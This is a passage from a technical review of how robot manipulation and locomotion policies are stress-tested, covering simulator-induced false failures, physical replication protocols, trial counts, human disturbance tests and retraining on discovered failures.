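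The estimation methods have also been tested much less on robots than on cars. In ManiSkill, LIBERO and RoboTwin, He and colleagues just counted failures. They used weighted estimates only for Go2 and the physical arm. They don't report a speed-up like those for cars, or a long random run to check the Go2 estimate against.

For homes, the second reading fits the evidence better. The largest and clearest gains in simulation came from small policies that receive exact measurements instead of camera images, and nobody has measured the frequencies that a household estimate would need. The first reading may still be right for walking robots and factory cells. It would be easy to test on Go2, because 280,000 random simulated rollouts of the original policy would contain about 100 failures, enough to check the weighted estimate to within roughly 20%. In a factory cell, engineers could take the target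 frequencies from the production log, estimate the failure rate in simulation, and compare the estimate with the failures recorded over the following month.

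## Repeating simulated failures on physical robots

A failure found in simulation may not occur on the physical robot. A search can settle on failures caused by errors in the simulated physics or the rendered images, just as it can settle on a judge's false alarms. Engineers who retrain on such a failure may be working on a problem the physical robot doesn't have.

### Failures that come from the simulator

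Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, describe a rollout in which the policy LingBot-VA puts a can in a basket and lets go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the task predicate records a failure.

They traced such ejections to PhysX, the physics engine behind the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark. A fixed threshold in its collision detection mishandled the small pieces of a thin wall, so the engine calculated that the can and the basket overlapped by about 21.5 mm when they weren't touching. It then removed the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which took a speed of about 5.4 metres per second, enough to throw the can out of the basket.

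On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included an ejection. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. A researcher searching over objects would soon have concluded, mostly wrongly, that thin-walled baskets make this policy fail.

To separate failures caused by the physics engine from those caused by the policy, Zhou and colleagues rebuilt each scene from its random seed, replayed the recorded motor commands exactly, and changed only the maximum speed at which the engine pushes overlapping objects apart. On the can task, 18 of LingBot-VA's 23 failures became successes. With a smaller collision threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. The speed limit is a less reliable fix than the threshold. When they applied the limit throughout new rollouts, success at another basket task fell from 87.5% to 50%,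 probably because the limit also affects contacts that the task needs.

Rendering can also vary between runs of the same simulated scene. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) started a scene twice from the same physical state with the same random seeds, and 39% of the pixels in the first overview image differed. Both rollouts succeeded but took different numbers of steps. A scenario that has failed once should therefore fail in several simulated reruns before anyone builds it for a physical robot.

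A simulated failure may also be an error by the oracle. When Song and colleagues rescored rollouts with their repaired predicates, 13% of the failures recorded for VPP, a policy in RoboDojo, became successes. In a RoboTwin task, the original predicate rejected a stapler that the robot had correctly placed on a mat, because the stapler was turned by 5 degrees. A person could have caught that error by watching the recording, without a physical trial.

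A second simulator can provide another check on a failure, but disagreement between simulators needs an explanation. In Kim's tests, a version of GR00T nearly always succeeded in one simulator and never in the other.

### Steps in a replication

A failure that survives these checks is worth trying on hardware. A careful replication has five steps:

1. Rebuild the scenario with real objects, and measure the properties that mattered in simulation, such as friction and weight.
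2. Match the start state. The tester can lay the first simulated image over the live camera picture and move the objects until the two line up.
3. Run the original scenario as a control, on the same robot and the same day. Otherwise a camera that someone bumped that morning could look like a confirmed failure.
4. Repeat both scenarios many times in random order, and have someone who doesn't know which result to expect score them.
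5. Compare how the robot fails as well as how often. If the mug slipped in simulation but the real arm hits the shelf, the trial has found a different failure, even if the success rates agree.

It also helps to test just inside the predicted limit, as Shi and colleagues did with orientation errors on their four-legged robot.

How closely to match the start state depends on what the tester wants to learn. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) studies an attack that corrupts the collision shapes of simulated training objects, so that the trained policy grasps badly. In its 360 physical trials, 60 for each pairing of policy and object, the robot received the object's known position and moved to the grasp planned from it. Without it, a centimetre's error in estimating the position could have ruined a good grasp, and the testers might have blamed the attack. This protocol tests only the grasp,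 so it can't show whether the whole system, cameras included, would fail in the same way.

### Geometric Red-Teaming

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) went from simulated search to physical trials and retraining, the most complete such sequence so far. They searched for object shapes that make a trained policy fail, keeping the policy frozen during the search.

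A simulated object is a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. Their program changes its shape as follows:

1. It marks 25 numbered points on the mesh and sends ChatGPT-4o four views of the object, with the coordinates of the points.
2. The model proposes groups of points to move. For a bowl, it suggested widening or narrowing the rim, changing the side profile, or changing the depth. A second prompt asks it to choose the best group, judged first by whether similar objects exist in the real world and then by whether the change could defeat a grasp.
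3. The program moves the chosen points, holds some other points still, and calculates a smooth surface that fits both.
4. The policy attempts the task with the new shape in many parallel simulations.
5. The program keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, copies them, shifts a random half of the moved points in each copy, and tests again.

The program tests 100 shapes, ten in each of ten rounds. A search takes between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card. Goel and colleagues can also limit the average distance the chosen points move. If a new shape exceeds the limit, the program shrinks all the movements in proportion. The model's suggested points were less reliable for unusual parts such as USB plugs, so a person can choose the points instead.

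The simulated tests covered three tasks: grasping 22 household objects, inserting a USB plug into a socket, and opening a drawer. For grasping, the worst shape found for each object cut the success rate by an average of 76% relative to the original object, or 58% with the limit on movement. Random changes to points chosen by a simple rule cut it by 63%, so the model and the guided search together added 13 percentage points. All of these reductions are somewhat too high because they are based on the lowest of many noisy success rates. Physical trials don't have this bias because they collect new results for a shape that has already been chosen.

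For the physical insertion test, Goel and colleagues printed two of the failing plugs in plastic. They first divided each shape into convex pieces, as they had for the simulator, so that the printed plug matched the simulated one. An xArm 6 robot then made 40 attempts with each shape, starting the plug from varied positions within the range used for training. For each failing shape, they also fine-tuned a copy of the policy on that shape and the original plug, entirely in simulation, and ran the copy on the real arm.

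| Policy | Plug | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 96% | 90% |
| Original | Shape 1 | 25% | 22.5% |
| Original | Shape 2 | 45% | 55% |
| Fine-tuned on shape 1 | Original | 87.5% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on shape 1 | Shape 1 | 87.8% | 90% |
| Fine-tuned on shape 2 | Original | 96% | 95% |
| Fine-tuned on shape 2 | Shape 2 | 93.8% | 82.5% |

The two columns agree well. The largest gap, 11 points in the last row, could be chance, with only 40 physical attempts. Goel and colleagues say that fine-tuning did not harm performance on the original plug, which seems right for shape 2 but doubtful for shape 1. The physical arm's drop from 90% to 85% is only two fewer successes in 40 attempts, but the drop from 96% to 87.5% in simulation, with 128 attempts each, is probably not chance.

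The physical tests used a Franka arm to grasp a mustard bottle and a screwdriver, each printed in its original shape and in one altered shape, with 20 attempts per shape. Altering the shape reduced the success rate from 80% to 30% for the bottle and from 90% to 35% for the screwdriver. The original and altered shapes were printed in the same plastic, so the material can't explain the difference.

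All four printed shapes caused failures on hardware, which is encouraging, but with only four shapes, the true replication rate could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. Nobody tested the drawer on a real robot. The insertion policy also received positions instead of camera images, so rendering errors could not affect it as they could a VLA. Goel and colleagues caution against assuming that results will transfer equally well for other tasks and objects.

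Their comparison is also about how often the robot failed. They describe some of the physical failures, including a plug that rotated in the gripper when it touched the socket, but they don't count how many simulated and physical failures happened in the same way.

### Scoring success and safety separately

Peng and colleagues compared simulation with hardware on both safety and success. Their benchmark contains 200 household tasks, each with a safety rule separate from the goal. They ran the comparison with three fine-tuned VLAs (π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6) on two tasks. In one, the robot must take a target object out of crowded tableware without toppling or dropping anything. In the other, it must open a drawer without harming the objects in the drawer's path.

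Each task had one physical scene. Each policy made 30 attempts in the original scene and 30 in an altered one, 15 with the target in a different colour and 15 with the objects moved. Each policy also made the same number of attempts in simulation. A program checked the safety rule in simulation, and the operator judged it on hardware. The table combines the three policies, so each figure is out of 90.

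| Scene | Succeeded, simulation | Succeeded, real | Unsafe, simulation | Unsafe, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, original | 57 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Tableware, altered | 41 | 49 | 0 | 53 |
| Drawer, original | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Drawer, altered | 10 | 10 | 19 | 37 |

Simulation predicted success rates well, with a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and physical rates across the 12 combinations of policy, task and scene. For the rate of unsafe rollouts, the correlation was 0.09. With only 12 pairs, this correlation is uncertain (a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6), but it gives no evidence that a tester could rely on the simulated safety rates.

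In the original drawer scene, the total number of unsafe attempts was similar in simulation (27) and on the real robot (29), but the results for individual policies differed widely. GR00T N1.6 was unsafe in 12 simulated and 21 real attempts, while the other two policies together were unsafe in 15 simulated and 8 real attempts. In the altered tableware scene, the real robot succeeded more often than the simulated one, but 28 of its 49 successes broke the safety rule.

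Part of the disagreement may come from scoring. The simulation counts tableware as toppled only when it tilts by more than 45 degrees, and the operator judging the physical trials may have been stricter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and also that the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. They could separate the two causes by asking the operator to score recordings of the simulated rollouts by the standard used in the physical trials.

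GR00T N1.6 sometimes knocked over the object in front of the drawer before opening it, both in simulation and on the real arm. Simulation may therefore be useful for finding what can go wrong in a task, even when it can't show how often it happens.

### How many physical trials are enough

Testers need few trials to confirm that a policy's success rate has collapsed. If a policy still succeeds 90% of the time in the new scenario, the probability of four or fewer successes in ten attempts is about 0.00015, so a tester who sees that result can be confident that the scenario is harder.

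Smaller effects are much harder to detect. A tester might call a failure confirmed after six or fewer successes in ten trials, which happens only 1.3% of the time if the true success rate is still 90%. But if the true rate has fallen to 80%, the tester will detect the change only 12% of the time.

The usual formula for the number of trials needed in each of two conditions, with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

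$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. With a control at 90%, it gives these numbers:

| Success rate in the new scenario | Trials per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17 |
| 70% | 59 |
| 80% | 196 |
| 85% | 682 |

Detecting a drop in success rate from 90% to 80% takes about 400 trials, including the control trials, or more than seven hours at the pace of Chen and colleagues' physical tests. That is a long time to spend on one scenario when a search can return hundreds.

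Common practice falls well short of this. *RoboLab* gives a 95% interval of about ±19 points for a success rate near 90% with 10 trials, and ±6 points with 100. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a stricter protocol from a team at Toyota Research Institute, which runs 50 blind physical rollouts for every combination of task, policy and condition and shuffles the order of the policies for each starting condition. By the formula above, 50 trials per condition are enough to detect a fall in success rate from 90% to about 68%. The team warned that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

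Testers can save trials by stopping early. If a robot's true success rate with a new plug shape were 90%, the chance of failing the first five attempts would be one in 100,000. After five such failures, another 35 attempts would add little evidence that the shape is harder. However, checking an ordinary statistical test after every trial raises the rate of false alarms, because a chance difference is likely to appear at some point. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential test designed for repeated checking. The test also accepts graded outcomes, not just success or failure, which can further reduce the number of trials.

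Testers who want to know how far to trust a simulator should spread their physical trials over many scenarios. With 400 trials, they could choose 40 simulated failures at random and run each one ten times. If 30 of the 40 also caused clear failures on hardware, the replication rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 59% to 87%. Spending all 400 trials on one scenario would give a precise result for that scenario but almost no information about the others. The failures should be chosen at random because testers who replicate only the most striking ones will probably get a higher rate.

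Ten trials can also clear a scenario too soon, since ten successes in a row still allow a failure rate of up to 26%.

### Failures that simulation never shows

A replication starts from simulated failures, so it can't reveal a weakness that doesn't appear in simulation. In Peng and colleagues' main benchmark of 55 tableware tasks, for example, seven policies made 5,775 simulated attempts without a safety violation. By the rule of three, this puts the violation rate in those simulated scenes below about 0.05%. That bound didn't apply to the physical arm, where 53 of 90 attempts in the altered scene were unsafe, and more simulated rollouts would only have tightened it.

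Simulators can hide failures. Some prevent slips by fixing objects to the gripper, as Yang and colleagues' did. Physics errors can also help the policy. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 16 of LingBot-VA's successful rollouts on the can task contained an ejection, and a can that flies out may land back in the basket. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) also describes errors in how simulated cloth stretches, drapes and rubs against itself, which would affect a robot that folds laundry. *EAST* (2026) injects faults into simulated copies of robot tasks. It lists contact forces, sensing, controller timing and the consequences of a failure as possible differences on hardware, and leaves physical tests to future work.

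Testers can find failures that simulation misses by running some of the physical trials on scenarios that the policy passes in simulation. If 100 such trials, drawn at random, produce no failure, the failure rate among those scenarios is probably below 3%. If one does fail, the tester can rebuild it in simulation and vary the friction, the controller delay or the camera noise until the simulated robot fails in the same way. The next search should then include whichever variable reproduced the failure. If none does, the tester has to keep checking for the failure on hardware.

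Very few trials are enough to reveal a large gap. At the rate seen in the altered tableware scene, five physical attempts in a row would all be safe only about 1% of the time.

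## People who disturb robots on purpose during physical tests

In most physical trials, the tester sets up a scene and then leaves it alone until the rollout ends. In a home, a child may take the mug while the arm is reaching for it. Some testers now interfere on purpose during a rollout. They may:

- move the target as the gripper approaches, or take it away
- block the gripper or knock it off course
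- undo a finished step, such as opening a drawer
- push or pull the robot
- change the instruction midway

Simulators reproduce some of these disturbances well. A program can move a mug or replace the instruction at any time step. A person's hand is harder to imitate, because it hides part of the mug from the camera and gives way when the gripper touches it. A simulator that fixes grasped objects to the gripper can't reproduce a person pulling the mug out.

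Simulated pushes are often unrealistic too, according to *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023). The simulated force often keeps pointing the same way while the robot's body turns, and its strength follows an idealised pattern such as a single spike. How long a real push lasts depends partly on how the robot moves in response.

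### Human opponents in a grasping game

Before people took this role, *Supervision via Competition* (2016) gave it to a second robot arm, which tried to snatch objects from the first in one of 36 ways. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, replaced the second arm with a person, though only in simulation. (This is a different Duan from the one who led the work on AHA.)

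Each of 25 volunteers watched a simulated Baxter robot grasp one of five objects. If the grasp held, the volunteer pressed a key to pull the object in one of six directions with a fixed force. The robot earned a full reward for keeping the object, a smaller reward if the volunteer pulled it away, and nothing for a failed grasp. After 45 attempts, which took about ten minutes, the researchers tested the robot's grasps against random pulls.

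Averaged over the five objects, the robot kept hold in 47% of tests after training against either people or a learned simulated opponent, and in 26% after training with no opponent. Training against people had its largest advantage over training against the simulated opponent with a stick, which came loose only when pulled along its length. Robots trained against people kept hold of the stick 67% of the time, compared with 54% for robots trained against the simulated opponent, which often pulled in other directions. Almost any pull could dislodge a bottle, and the corresponding results were 40% and 38%.

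One volunteer was told to make the robot fail, but stopped using the pulls that were difficult for it and began to help it. In a separate experiment with all five objects, one researcher played the opponent for 200 attempts. The robot then withstood random pulls in 34% of tests, compared with 22% after the same amount of training against the simulated opponent. A skilled opponent may be more useful than a volunteer, but this result comes from one person and one training run.

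### One person disturbs while another corrects

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) had people disturb physical robots in *Adversarial Data Collection*, mainly to collect better training data. One operator steers the robot remotely while a second interferes. When the gripper comes within 15 cm of a piece of fruit, the second operator moves or turns the fruit, so the first has to aim again. After the grasp, the second operator may change the instruction to name a different plate. The recordings therefore include corrections and second attempts, which ordinary demonstrations mostly lack.

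Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of π0 on 120 ordinary demonstrations and another on 80 disturbed ones. The disturbed demonstrations were longer and contained slightly more camera frames in total. An evaluator then moved the fruit or the plate during physical tests, with ten trials per task. The copy trained on disturbed demonstrations succeeded 88% of the time on average, while the copy trained on ordinary demonstrations never succeeded.

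The second result is weak evidence about disturbances. The ordinary copy, whose training data had the fruit in the middle of the table, also scored zero when the fruit lay elsewhere and nobody interfered. A policy that can't pick up fruit lying still in a new place will fail too when someone moves the fruit there. The table height also varied in the disturbed demonstrations but not in the ordinary ones. To isolate the effect of the interference, the team would need a third copy, trained on undisturbed demonstrations with equally varied fruit positions and table heights.

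The two sets took almost the same time per frame to record and label, but the disturbed set needed two people. If the second operator stays throughout the recording, the disturbed set takes about 1.8 times as many person-hours. Even so, training on a fifth of the disturbed data gave an average success rate of 65% across still and disturbed tests, compared with 24% for training on all the ordinary data. The approach may suit small policies less well. A simpler policy trained on disturbed data wavered during grasps when the object's height changed, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too small to learn such varied behaviour.

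### Disturbances in current evaluations

*VLA-Corrector* (2026) tested π0.5 on a physical arm. π0.5 succeeded in 42 of 60 trials on ordinary pick-and-place tasks and in 24 of 60 on tasks where a person shifted the object or its destination. These were separate groups of tasks, so the disturbances may not explain the whole gap.

One likely cause of the failures is that π0.5 keeps carrying out actions that it predicted before the object moved. The correction method adds a small network that predicts how the camera image should change. If the real image keeps differing from the prediction, the program discards the remaining actions and gets new ones from the policy. This raised the number of successes with disturbances from 24 to 41. Without disturbances, the number rose only from 42 to 47, which could be chance.

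*Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026) compares versions of a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid that were trained with and without varied hand positions and forces on the hands. A trial failed if the robot lost its balance, took a step it couldn't recover from, or needed the overhead safety frame. The table gives successes out of ten trials.

| Training | Torso pull | Torso push | Hand pull | Hand push | Sideways hand pull |
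|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Varied hand positions | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Varied hand positions and forces | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The differences in the torso columns could easily be chance, but most of those in the hand columns are too large to be. The tester pulled through a force gauge, within a range such as 20 to 40 newtons, but pushed without measuring the force, so the best controller could have scored better because it was pushed more gently. To check for this kind of bias in the hand pulls, the team repeated them on that controller at 50 to 70 newtons, and it again passed all ten, but they did no such check for the pushes.

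Many studies include disturbances only in example recordings, which show that a robot can recover but not how often it does. *FORGE* (2026) presents representative recordings of a humanoid recovering from a 30-newton push on the wrist and from having its body dragged 50 cm. *ARSTAG* (2026) includes selected recordings in which an operator moves the target, separate from its 40 counted trials. In *LexiconVLA* (2026), a person closes a drawer that the robot has just opened, and the robot opens it again. The physical humanoid in *Workhorse* (2026) recovers from disturbances while moving boxes, but the success counts come from simulation, where pushes reduced successes from 77 to 64 in 100 episodes.

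### Making the tests comparable

Testers need a written protocol because two people told only to disturb a robot will do different things. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) lists four disturbances, each with its own success condition. In one, the robot has to put a doll on an empty plate, or in an empty bowl if no plate is empty. While the robot is placing the doll, something drops onto the plate, so the robot now has to put the doll in a bowl to succeed. In *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), the tester may move the target only to places where the robot can still see and reach it, so that the task stays possible.

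For the mug task, one entry in a protocol might be:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Disturbance | Slide the mug 10 cm to the left |
| Moment | When the gripper first comes within 15 cm of the mug |
| Method | A hooked stick, with the tester outside the arm's reach |
| Success | The mug stands on the shelf within 60 seconds of the slide |
| Void trial | The mug moved less than 8 cm or more than 12 cm, or the stick touched the arm |

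Someone should decide whether a trial is void without knowing how it ended. Otherwise, a team could discard failures it doesn't like.

The robot's state is a better cue for a disturbance than elapsed time, because a slow policy may still be far from the mug after five seconds. But people take about a quarter of a second to react, and a gripper moving at 20 cm per second travels 5 cm in that time. The robot's computer could play a tone when the robot reaches the chosen state, so that at least the cue is the same for every policy.

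Some rollouts never reach the state chosen for the disturbance. *DiMuRe* (2026) planned for a program to move the object's destination in 40 runs of π0.5, but this happened in only 22. The move didn't apply to 13 of the tasks, and the robot never reached the trigger in 5 runs. The overall success rate was 90%, compared with 97.5% without disturbances. If all four failures came from the 22 disturbed runs, their success rate was 82%. The log records separately whether each move began, whether it finished and whether the task succeeded, and other tests need to do the same.

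Blinding testers to which policy is running matters more here than in ordinary trials, because the tester affects the rollout as well as the score. A tester who hopes a policy will pass may move a mug late or gently without noticing. In *SiMDex* (2026), the evaluation team also decides when the robot has finished one step and should receive the next instruction. The team is blinded, as RoboArena's evaluators are. Testers may still recognise a policy from the way the arm moves, so it helps to fix the list of disturbances before the session.

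Testers' attention and fatigue also change during a session. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) shuffles the order of the policies for each starting scene, as the Toyota Research Institute team does, so that changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention affect each policy about equally. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) also schedules breaks to limit fatigue.

Differences between testers are harder to remove. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) has one person score all the trials of a task so that every policy is held to the same standard, but the result still depends on that person. A second tester could repeat some of the trials to measure the difference. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time with one tester and 80% with the other, the usual formula requires about 78 trials per tester to detect the gap reliably.

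### Measuring and replaying a push

Weng and colleagues struck a Digit humanoid 36 times with a pneumatic ram, instead of hands or feet, while it walked on the spot under three controllers. The ram, a type used in crash and helmet research, weighs 6.4 kg, and its speed is repeatable to within 0.1 metres per second. The best controller withstood an impact of 26.4 kg·m/s, about the same as the average punch of an Olympic boxer.

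They recommend setting limits by momentum rather than peak force, because peak force also depends on how long the robot stays in contact. The same blow produces a different peak force when the controller yields than when it stiffens.

Even with this precision, harder blows did not always have worse results. One controller fell at 3.89 metres per second but recovered at 4.23, and another recovered at 3.214 but fell at 3.216. Weng and colleagues recorded which foot was on the ground at each impact but did not try to control it, because they consider a robot's gait part of what they are testing. That is a fair way to test, but it means that each speed must be tested many times, and 36 impacts are too few to find a controller's limit.

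The log should have enough detail for another team to recreate the disturbance. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the times of disturbances and retries as its robots open doors and sort balls. Times alone are not enough to test a different policy, which may reach the door sooner. An entry such as "mug moved 11 cm left when the gripper was 13 cm away" does not depend on the policy's speed. A program can repeat that movement in simulation, or a second arm can do it on the real table.

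### People compared with automatic search

People can invent disturbances that are missing from a program's list of variables, such as dropping something onto a plate. They also notice odd behaviour that an automated success check accepts. But they are poor at finding rare failures by repetition, because one person can run only a few hundred physical trials a day.

People aren't always better at finding the worst moment to interfere. Shi and colleagues' volunteers did far worse than the learned adversary. People also adapt. One of Duan and colleagues' volunteers switched to a new direction once the robot had learned to resist the first. Adapting helps people find failures, but it makes a comparison between policies unfair if the last policy tested faces a more experienced opponent.

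Human testing and automated search work well together if the human testing comes first. A few hours of unscripted interference can show which kinds of disturbance matter. A program can then vary their timing, direction and size in simulation, and testers can repeat the worst cases on the robot under a written protocol.

### Protecting robots and testers

Weng and colleagues attached Digit loosely to an overhead rail and put foam on both the robot and the ram. They stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row, so one controller received only 9 impacts and the others 13 and 14. The rail kept the robot from hitting the floor, so they judged falls by eye and from the recorded motion.

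Safety stops also need a scoring rule. *DiMuRe* counts a stopped run as a failure, even if the objects end up in the right place. Without such a rule, a team could raise a policy's score by stopping its most dangerous runs and leaving them out of the results.

Protecting people is harder because many disturbances bring them close to the robot. In the *SiMDex* protocol, nobody enters the workspace during a trial, and staff can halt the robot, but Huang and colleagues had the robot take fruit from a person's moving hand. Testers can keep some distance by using tools, such as the plastic pipe in the G1 tests. They can also slow the arm, but this makes the test easier because the arm moves less far in the wrong direction before the policy reacts.

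## Retraining policies on the failures found

Once engineers confirm a failure, they have a scenario they can rebuild and a recording of the robot failing. How they use these depends on how the policy learns.

In reinforcement learning, the trainer adds the failure scenario to the ones the policy practises on. The policy tries many movements and receives a reward for those that work, so nobody has to know the solution beforehand. This suits walking robots, which are quick to simulate. A physical robot gets far fewer attempts, and a single success-or-failure score at the end of each one doesn't show which movement to change.

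In *FIERCE*, Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) try to learn more from each physical attempt. Their policy is a small network for one task, such as putting a peg in a hole, and is first trained to imitate successful rollouts. Failed rollouts help to train a separate evaluator network, which estimates how far the task has advanced and how likely the robot is to fail if it makes its next movements. During practice, the policy's reward increases with progress and decreases with estimated risk, and a bonus or penalty is added for the verified outcome. The risk term is useful because pushing a misaligned connector towards its socket looks like progress but may jam it, while pulling back to realign it loses progress but makes success more likely.

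The evaluator learns risk mainly from final outcomes, which don't show when a rollout went wrong. Halfway through simulated rollouts of unfamiliar tasks, its risk scores had an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance level. Penalizing risk too heavily could also make the policy too cautious to finish the task.

Imitation learning can't use a failed rollout directly, because the policy would learn to copy the mistake. Someone has to demonstrate success in the same scenario, either by steering the robot or by writing a planner that can do the task. A successful demonstration also confirms that the task can be done in that scenario.

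The trainer can retrain the policy without new demonstrations if the change that caused the failure shouldn't affect the robot's movements. For example, if a coloured lamp causes the failure, the arm should move as it did before, so the trainer can recolour the images in the old demonstrations and keep the recorded actions.

### Choosing the mix

Search programs rarely return a balanced set of failures. Suppose one returns 236 drops of slippery mugs and 3 collisions between the elbow and the shelf. If the trainer samples uniformly from this set, almost 99% of the examples will show slippery mugs, and the policy will get little training in avoiding the shelf. Sampling equal numbers of each kind would fix this, but it would also give a yearly failure as much weight as a daily one. If the nominal distribution is known, the trainer can weight the failures by how often they occur in use.

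The trainer also has to decide how much ordinary data to include. If a share $s$ of each training batch comes from $n_{\text{new}}$ new demonstrations and the rest from $n_{\text{old}}$ old ones, each new demonstration appears

$$\frac{s / n_{\text{new}}}{(1-s) / n_{\text{old}}}$$

times as often as each old one. With 3,000 old demonstrations, 300 new ones and $s = 0.2$, the ratio is 2.5. With only 20 new ones it is nearly 40, and the policy may memorise those 20 movements without learning to handle the condition.

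### Predicting which conditions need new data

Majumdar and colleagues retrained a grasping policy on a mix close to the one with 300 new demonstrations. Their program, RoboART, predicts which conditions will make a policy fail, so the team can collect demonstrations under those conditions without first testing the robot in every condition.

The tests used two policies that generate actions by removing noise step by step. Both learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations that a motion planner produced under fixed lighting on a pink table. One policy plans a route to a point near the object and then switches to fine control, while the other predicts all its movements directly. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 ordinary trials.

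RoboART makes its predictions in four steps:

1. An image-editing model changes ordinary camera images to show a new condition, such as blue light or a laptop on the table. It makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
2. The policy's own network turns each edited image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. RoboART measures how far this list is from those of the most similar training images.
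3. It sets a distance threshold using ordinary images that the policy didn't train on. If the policy fails 35% of the time in ordinary conditions, the threshold is the distance that about 35% of these images exceed.
4. It predicts that the failure rate in the new condition will equal the share of edited images beyond the threshold. If 80 of 100 images with blue light exceed it, the predicted success rate is 20%.

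RoboART therefore uses unfamiliarity as a stand-in for failure. The two need not match, so Majumdar and colleagues checked with more than 500 physical trials. They tested each policy at least 20 times in each of twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. The predicted and measured rankings of the conditions had correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 means the same order.

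The predicted success rates had an average error of 0.10 for the policy that switches to fine control and 0.19 for the other. The first error is roughly the noise to expect from 20 trials, since even perfect predictions would show an average error of up to about 0.09. The second is too large to be explained that way, although Majumdar and colleagues describe both as roughly the expected noise. The second policy's predictions also depended more on RoboART's settings, so a team with a new policy may need some physical trials to choose the settings.

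The image-editing model doesn't move shadows when it changes the light, and it edits the overhead and wrist camera images separately, so an added object can have a different shape in each view. The method also can't represent changes with no visible effect, such as a heavier mug.

The team retrained the policy for which RoboART's predictions were more accurate, focusing on blue light, a blue table and the changed table height, the three conditions RoboART ranked worst for it. They collected about 100 demonstrations in each, which took roughly an hour per condition, and fine-tuned the policy with 80% old and 20% new data in every batch. Success in those conditions rose by a factor of 2 to 7. It also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 in the other light and table colours, where they had collected no new data, and improved in ordinary conditions.

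Factors like these are unstable when the starting rate is low. If a policy succeeds in two of 20 trials (10%), one more lucky success would cut a sevenfold gain to less than fivefold. The comparison also lacks a copy of the policy fine-tuned on 300 extra demonstrations from ordinary or randomly chosen conditions. Ordinary performance rose too, so some of the gain may have come simply from more data and training. The team didn't retest the retrained policy with the four distracting objects or the person, so the results can't rule out new failures in those conditions.

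### Searching again after each repair

Retraining a policy can change where it fails, so a team that keeps testing on the old failures may wrongly conclude that it has fixed everything. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) therefore alternates between searching for failures and repairing policies. It keeps a set of candidate policies and a set of failure scenarios. In each round it draws new policies that handle the current failures, then new scenarios in which the current policies fail.

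When it draws failures, it favours scenarios that are both likely and severe, and it starts with likely scenarios before moving to rarer and more damaging ones. When it draws policies, it favours those with a low value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J(\theta,\phi_i)-J^*\big]_+ \;+\; \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ are the parameters of the new policy, $\theta_0$ are those of the original, and $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ are the failure scenarios. $J$ is the cost of a rollout, which fails if its cost exceeds $J^*$. The bracket is roughly the excess over $J^*$, or zero if there is none. The last term keeps the new parameters close to the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this constraint. This should help preserve ordinary behaviour, but a small change in parameters can still change behaviour a lot in some scenarios, and the formula includes no check for that.

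Dawson and colleagues tested RADIUM on twelve simulated problems, including drone formations, power grids, driving, and grasping a box or a mug. They gave each method the same number of simulations and measured failure rates on 1,000 new scenarios from the nominal distribution. On the problems without cameras, RADIUM had lower failure rates than methods that look for the worst scenario and train on it. Some of those methods did poorly on problems with cameras, while both versions of RADIUM kept failures low.

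The physical test used a tenth-scale car that had to overtake two others. The policy failed in 4.4% of 1,000 simulated scenarios before repair and 0.6% afterwards. On the real car, failures fell from 5 in 20 trials to 1 in 20. Dawson and colleagues describe this as five times safer, but the difference could be due to chance. The original policy also failed almost six times as often on the real car as in simulation, so the simulated rate of 0.6% probably understates the repaired car's real failure rate.

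In the simulated version of this task, the repaired policy drove less aggressively and avoided a risky overtake. Developers may want a car to be more cautious, but a household robot could stop dropping wet mugs by refusing to pick them up. A team therefore has to measure completed tasks as well as failures.

RADIUM would be hard to apply to a VLA. The largest policy it was tested on has 266,000 parameters, and it has to sample and test whole sets of policies. In the grasping problems, only the positions of the object and one distractor varied, four numbers in total, and Dawson and colleagues ran these problems only in simulation.

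### Building new scenes around one failure

A large network usually learns little from one example. Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025), in *Fail2Progress*, turn a single physical failure into a small simulated training set. (This is a different Huang from the one who had people disturb the robot during demonstrations.)

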